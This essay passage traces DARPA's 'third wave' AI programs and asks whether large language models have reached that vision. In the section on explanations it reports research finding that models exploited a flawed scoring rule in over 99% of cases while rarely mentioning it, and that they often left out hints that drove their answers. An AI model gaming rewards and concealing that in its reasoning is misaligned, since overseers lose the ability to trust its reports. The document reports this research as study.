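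An experiment funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, with no stated link to CREATE, gives some idea of the difficulty. *Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Martinez-Lorenzo, Hudack and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of ten drones in three groups. The first group had to follow a person to a car, the second to track the car, and the third to follow the person who got out. Two of three drones succeeded in the first group, three of four in the second and one of three in the third, where the other two never took off. Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues count the mission as a success because the team as a whole finished it. However, they had planned the sequence in advance, so lost messages, poor light and navigation errors caused problems even though the drones didn't have to handle unexpected events.

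DARPA has since returned to the subject with *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a call posted on 10 June 2026 that seeks "decentralized multi-agentic AI collectives". The agency evidently did not consider the problem solved, whatever CREATE's teams found.

### Games, circuits, confidence and chips

The other topics fit the vision less closely. DARPA's *Gamebreaker*, for projects to begin in May 2020, concerned balance in video games. A game is balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Developers usually balance a game by releasing it, collecting statistics, and strengthening or weakening whatever seems unfair. DARPA wanted AI to work out which features determine the balance and predict how a new weapon or rule would upset it. Each team had to repeat the exercise on a second game of a different type and predict the effects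 of changes the government chose. These requirements are good safeguards against a method that works only on its inventors' own examples.

DARPA's *Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO)*, from September 2020, dealt with old equipment whose documentation is disorganized. Aircraft and satellites stay in service for decades, and the engineers who replace their electronics may not know what the original designers intended. REPO's software would read circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings and source code, work out which files belonged together, and summarize the design for an analyst. Its goal for inferring design intent was fairly modest. In the final milestone, the software should recognize from a circuit board's main chip and connections that the board is an Ethernet device.

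DARPA identifies both as AIE topics in its calls. MeriTalk describes another, In Pixel Intelligent Processing (IP2), as a potential AIE topic at the time of DARPA's notice. IP2 was meant to run neural networks inside camera sensors with a tenth of the usual operations. MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks New Ideas for ‘Third Wave’ of AI Evolution* (2022) reports the call for Enabling Confidence, which was meant to improve machine learning. Another topic, FACT, concerned accountability in conversation. The verdicts on Enabling Confidence and FACT are more tentative than the others because they are based on the topics' stated subjects.

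| Topic | Match with the third wave | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gamebreaker | Partial: models, adaptation | The software had to model what causes imbalance, but researchers, rather than the software, would carry the method over to a second game. |
| REPO | Partial: models, explanation | It would build a model of a design and summarize it for people, but only for kinds of file that its developers had prepared it to read. |
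| Enabling Confidence | Probably trust | Knowing how far to rely on a learned system gives people grounds for trust, but does not require the system to model or explain anything. |
| FACT | Probably communication and trust | Accountability in conversation bears on both, whether or not the machine has an explanatory model. |
| IP2 | Little or none | A network that uses less energy is still a second-wave network. |

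IP2 is the clearest example of DARPA using the third-wave label loosely. Its targets were to match the accuracy of the best existing networks and cut a combined measure of energy and delay 20-fold. In the notice, DARPA linked the project to the third wave through its test data, a set of driving videos with varied places, weather and partly hidden objects. Varied data make the test harder, but a network can pass it without an explanatory model. IP2 fits Prabhakar's list of third-wave technologies, which included embedded machine learning, but not her definition. DARPA also mentions AIE hardware projects on new processor designs and on photonics, which uses light instead of electric current.

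The hardware may still be a good investment, since a drone meant to reason for itself needs a processor it can carry. But a third-wave label broad enough to include that hardware no longer helps anyone choose between projects.

### Battlefield aims and "basic research"

DARPA said Gamebreaker's purpose was to help develop "winning warfighting strategies". Critics have long objected to military funding of university research because it serves such purposes. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that the category of "basic research" enlists academics in military projects while sheltering them from the moral questions. They collected 7,187 Defense Department documents, dated from 2007 to 2023, from the federal grants website and read a selection closely. One fellowship call invites "blue sky" research with no particular product in mind, but requires it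 to serve long-term national security needs. They also identify a recurring "one small problem" argument, in which a funder praises a technology, admits a limitation, and offers money to fix it.

CREATE is not among the calls they discuss, so it is a useful check on their argument, much of which applies here too. DARPA invited "basic or applied research" without separating the two, and sought "theoretical foundations" for machines that commanders would send on missions. It presented the shortcomings of swarms and MDPs as the problem that needed funding. Herd describes Maryland's DARPA-funded project as "foundational research" on robots that cooperate and find creative solutions. She says that DARPA develops technology for the military, but does not mention combat. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons, also lists the project in its *CREATE Context Reasoning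 for Autonomous Teaming*, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the research is far from practical use.

The charge that the label "basic" shelters researchers is weaker here. The CREATE call referred to command and control, missions and commanders, and Gamebreaker's military purpose was even harder for applicants to miss. The label may still reassure someone who reads only a university's press release. But AIE's calls mostly illustrate Widder and colleagues' other point, that military funders often do not separate basic from applied research.

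DARPA's justification is that early investment in science and technology has a "long-term positive impact on our Nation's security", and in a September 2024 notice it added that AIE would help the United States keep its technological advantage. Widder and colleagues object that the defense establishment treats this premise as beyond dispute. The two sides also address different questions. National advantage may be a good reason for a government to fund CREATE, but a researcher who accepts that reason still has to decide whether to help build machines that act in war without direct human control.

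### The third wave leaves the announcement

DARPA reissued AIE's general announcement several times. It first renewed the program in August 2019, according to a copy of DARPA's text at Granted AI, and REPO came under a 2020 version. *DARPA Releases Program Announcement for AI Exploration Initiative* (Cooper, 2023) reports that DARPA was still seeking "third wave" applications that would overcome the limitations of the first two waves in a notice posted on 21 August 2023.

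The summary DARPA posted on 13 September 2024 does not mention waves of AI, though it keeps the phrase "trusted and collaborative partners". The omission is weak evidence that DARPA changed its mind, because the notice is numbered DARPA-PA-23-04 and so probably belongs to the August 2023 announcement. A short summary may also have left the term out.

DARPA published its next announcement, DARPA-PA-25-03, on 5 December 2024 with the same summary. In a fuller description carried by OrangeSlices AI, the agency sought to explore "what the AI science and technologies of the future could be". This wording closely follows the 2018 announcement, in which DARPA asked what third-wave science and technology "could be", and it looks as though someone removed the reference to the third wave. DARPA also opens the new description by observing that current AI is already producing "powerful new capabilities".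 It still promised to make awards within 90 days.

That announcement closed on 4 December 2025, and DARPA does not appear to have issued a successor, so AIE may have lapsed. The agency still makes small, fast awards for AI research. It has used Disruptioneering, the process on which it modeled AIE, for a topic on high-assurance AI, with a limit of $2 million, twice AIE's. DARPA also presented a joint effort with the National Science Foundation in *AI Forge* (June 2026). The stated reason for the effort is that companies neglect many AI problems that matter for national security because they see no immediate commercial use for the answers.

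## The third-wave idea in the age of large language models, 2020–2026

In March 2019, six months after DARPA announced AI Next, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay that took the opposite view. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computation, then overtake it. His argument implies that a system like BPL, with its hand-built model of pen strokes, should lead for a few years and then lose to a simpler network, which is roughly what happened with handwritten characters.

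GPT-3 was an early sign that the same might be true of other third-wave abilities. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe it as a neural network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text. Networks of this kind are called large language models (LLMs). A user could put a few worked examples of a new task in the prompt, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern. In symbols, it computed

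$$P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x),$$

where the $x_i$ and $y_i$ are example questions and answers, $x$ is the new question, and $k$ might be anything from one to 100. The network's weights did not change. Launchbury had described learning as tens of thousands of small corrections to those weights, and here some of it took place within a single calculation.

GPT-3 often did not learn the rule behind the examples. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got only about 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right. A person who knows how to carry a digit also makes more mistakes on longer sums, but far fewer than GPT-3 did.

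### Which wave language models belong to

Launchbury returned to his three-wave scheme in a 2023 talk, *The Trajectory of AI*. By then "ChatGPT and friends" had arrived and people were making "many crazy claims" about them, according to Galois's abstract for the talk. He offered the three waves as a way to understand LLMs and discuss how to use them. The abstract does not assign LLMs to a wave. Other writers do, but they disagree about which one, mostly because they define "third wave" differently.

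In *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (2021), Sheth and Thirunarayan described the third wave as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. They preferred a design in which a neural network recognizes objects and relationships in raw data and records them in a graph, and a rule-based system reasons over the graph. They considered GPT-3 an example of what goes wrong without the reasoning stage, because some of its text made sense sentence by sentence but not as a whole.

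In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) call ChatGPT and similar systems the pinnacle of the second wave. They describe the third wave as "cognitive AI", which learns continuously as it works, whereas an LLM acquires almost all its knowledge before anyone uses it. Voss works for AIGO.ai, and the paper recommends a cognitive design that he and Jovanović had proposed elsewhere.

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses "third wave" to mean deep learning, from the 2010s to the present, together with a growing concern for users' needs. By that definition, the third wave had already begun when Launchbury described it as the future. Xu still wants much of what DARPA wanted, including systems that people can interpret and that draw on both human knowledge and data.

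Whether the third wave has arrived therefore depends heavily on its definition. It is easier to determine whether machines now have the abilities DARPA hoped for.

### Adapting to unfamiliar tasks

The best evidence on adaptation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts a system into small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The system has to explore, work out what its actions do, and infer what counts as winning. When the test launched, people could solve every game.

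ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two "harnesses", programs that connect a model to the test. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
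| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Results had already differed between setups in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

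The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point in its title. The same weights produced both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, and preserving a model's own reasoning does not give it the rules of a game. The high score is good evidence that the model can adapt, and the lower one is evidence that it needs an adequate working memory to do so.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact "symbolic world models", writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its world models come close to the explanatory models in Prabhakar's definition of the third wave.

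Two gaps remain, and one is robustness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls it the key question. He expects many problems in open-ended tasks and the best performance where answers can be verified. An ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal that players must work out for themselves, and finishing a level confirms a correct guess. Drones that come across a collapsed bridge get no such confirmation that they should look for stranded drivers.

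The other gap is lasting learning. Astra keeps what it works out about a game in its notes and preserved reasoning, but its weights don't change. Voss and Jovanović's objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because a pre-trained model can clearly adapt during a task, but it still applies to skills that are supposed to accumulate over months.

### Reliability on individual cases

Launchbury's main complaint about second-wave systems was that they were impressive on average but unreliable in any one case. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested almost exactly this in 18 models. It used 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they got credit only for consistent success over repeated tries and close variants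 of each question.

Random errors alone can cause a drop of that size, since a system that is right 97% of the time gets all five of five independent tries right only about 86% of the time. The questions overrepresent known weak points, so 86% is not an estimate of how models perform on ordinary easy questions, but the complaint from 2017 clearly still applies.

However, the causes have changed. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with errors on text. Launchbury had graded the second wave "very good" at perceiving and "minimal" at reasoning, but on this test, nine years later, the best models were better at reasoning than at perceiving.

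### Explanations and what drove the answer

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), a retrospective by Gunning and colleagues, reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

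These findings concern whether explanations help people. They do not resolve the objection to Launchbury's cat example, which is that a helpful explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer.

LLMs made it possible to test this more directly, because many now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

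The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offered a more optimistic interpretation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When METR gave models hints that required a substantial calculation to use, the models almost always revealed in their reasoning that they had used them. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it needs to write out the steps of a long calculation.

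Together the experiments suggest that, as with BPL, an explanation is trustworthy to the extent that the system needed it to reach the answer. By that standard, LLMs have part of the third-wave ability to explain, mainly on hard problems. The experiments used 2025 models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### More computation, or a combination of waves

One reading of this record is that Sutton was right and scaled-up second-wave methods produced most of the abilities expected of the third wave. LLMs learn new tasks from a few examples, talk with people in ordinary language, and now infer the rules of unfamiliar games. Nobody wrote those rules into Astra, and its developer has not disclosed any hand-built reasoning module. Even its symbols came from training. DARPA had proposed special research to obtain such abilities, but companies obtained them largely by continuing with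 neural networks.

The rival reading is that the waves had to be combined, as Launchbury said at the end of his original talk. Marcus, who campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates them. Neurosymbolic AI combines the waves explicitly. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who works on automated reasoning at Amazon, describes it as joining symbolic tools, such as theorem provers, to statistical ones, such as LLMs.

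Mathematics provides the clearest case. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. People wrote those rules by hand, so Lean is first-wave technology in DARPA's terms. Readers do not need to trust the model if they trust Lean and check that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

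The models found the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day, so the logical system verified an idea that the learned system had already produced. Lean is also a poor counterexample to Sutton, because he objected to building in knowledge of a particular subject, and Lean's core contains rules of logic but no knowledge of waves.

Each of the two readings therefore explains a different ability better. Scaling explains most of the progress on adaptation, while the strongest guarantees of reliability still come from adding hand-built components. Marcus was only partly vindicated. He was right that symbolic models would be useful, but Astra's emerged inside a learned system. The guarantees also cover only questions that someone can state formally. Lean can check a theorem about waves, but no one knows how to state a theorem whose proof would show that a frozen river is a sensible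 road.

### DARPA's course after AI Next

DARPA had backed hybrid systems well before these results. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, it issued a call for them, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). In the call, DARPA noted that industry was pursuing accuracy through models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and described the trend as "not sustainable" because of the data and computation it required. As a forecast, this was wrong, at least through 2026. DARPA also objected that military systems often have little data and no access to a large data center, and that they must operate in places they have never encountered. This objection has held up better.

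ANSR's proposed remedy was to alternate between two kinds of learning. A network adjusts its weights to fit the data. A second procedure then looks for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that could have produced the same data. The result feeds back into the network, and the cycle repeats until the symbolic description stops changing. DARPA offered this design as an example and expected researchers to propose others. It wanted to demonstrate the approach on an autonomous reconnaissance mission in a crowded city.

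Launchbury's explanatory models are easy to recognize in this plan. DARPA also defined "trustworthy", a word it had used loosely in 2018. A trustworthy system had to withstand natural and deliberate disturbances, come with evidence about its safety, and behave predictably relative to a specification.

Trust became the main theme the following year. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* presents AI Forward, an initiative built around two workshops in summer 2023 with about 200 participants. It lists three lines of research: theory about what AI can and cannot do, engineering methods for systems that work outside the laboratory, and teamwork between people and machines. DARPA still wanted to "push beyond second-wave machine learning techniques toward contextual reasoning capabilities".

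Kathleen Fisher, who then directed Launchbury's old office, gave a more recent reason in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). She said that "game-changing AI" was already available, but that its trustworthiness was a problem and researchers struggled to understand why it worked in some cases. AI Forward participants narrowed some 800 ideas to 35, and DARPA planned three AIE topics informed by the results. DARPA has since marked AI Next as complete.

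The agency's closest return to the original vision came in February 2026 with the CLARA program. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), program manager Benjamin Grosof rates existing methods much as Launchbury had. Machine learning applies widely and handles conversation well, but it makes errors and is hard to verify or explain. Automated reasoning (AR), which draws conclusions from explicit rules, is verifiable and explainable, but it applies narrowly and can become too slow to use. Grosof criticizes industry for centering its systems on machine learning and argues that "tacking on specialized AR pieces is insufficient." He wants to integrate logic "throughout the guts" of machine learning.

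One system he cites, DeepProbLog, illustrates how that can work. Its best-known task is to add two handwritten digits. A network looks at each image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and a logical rule defines addition. If $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ are the network's probabilities, then

$$P(\text{sum} = s) = \sum_{a+b=s} p_1(a)\,p_2(b).$$

Suppose the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, and the second a 70% chance of being a 5 and a 30% chance of being a 6. The probability that the sum is 12 is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, because only 7 and 5 fit. If a trainer says the correct sum is 12, the correction passes back through the rule and makes the network more confident in both the 7 and the 5. The network learns to read digits even though nobody has labelled them, and the system can justify its answer by citing the two digits.

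CLARA defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". Software must prove each output automatically, and an expert in the subject who knows no logic must be able to follow the proof and edit the knowledge behind it. Each step of the explanation should expand into no more than about ten others. The systems must also make no more errors than the best existing ones. In the first phase, researchers must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. In the second, they must combine at least three kinds in all, and their systems must need less training data than existing methods.

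Speed is the other technical problem. Describing every possible relationship among 600 yes-or-no statements takes a table of $2^{600}$ probabilities, more than $10^{180}$. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, $60 \times 2^{10}$, or 61,440, are enough. Grosof hopes that this kind of structure will make rich reasoning practical. But a system that treats related statements as independent will quickly calculate the wrong answer.

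Proof has a similar limit. In the digit example, the addition is always correct, but if the network reads a 7 as a 1, the system will give a valid proof of a wrong sum. One of Grosof's military examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Logic can guarantee that the system obeys the rule whenever it registers a bus, but the system still has to recognize the bus, and the best models in Kelly and colleagues' test failed most often at perception. CLARA tries to address this by extending the assurance of rules to the learned components themselves, which is the hardest part of the program and has the least evidence so far.

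Grosof's evidence for the value of rules comes from an easier field, banking regulation, which already consists of written rules, like the tax code in Launchbury's first-wave example. In a 2015 pilot he helped run, software checked compliance with a US banking regulation about 1,000 times faster than the existing, mostly manual process, with about a hundredth of the false alarms.

DARPA designed AIE to fund speculative third-wave work like CLARA, but AIE's last announcement had closed, and the agency issued CLARA as a "Disruption Opportunity" under Disruptioneering. The schedule allows 24 months for the work, which DARPA expected to begin on 22 June 2026. The three research areas DARPA lists for AI Forge, its joint effort with the National Science Foundation, are interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.
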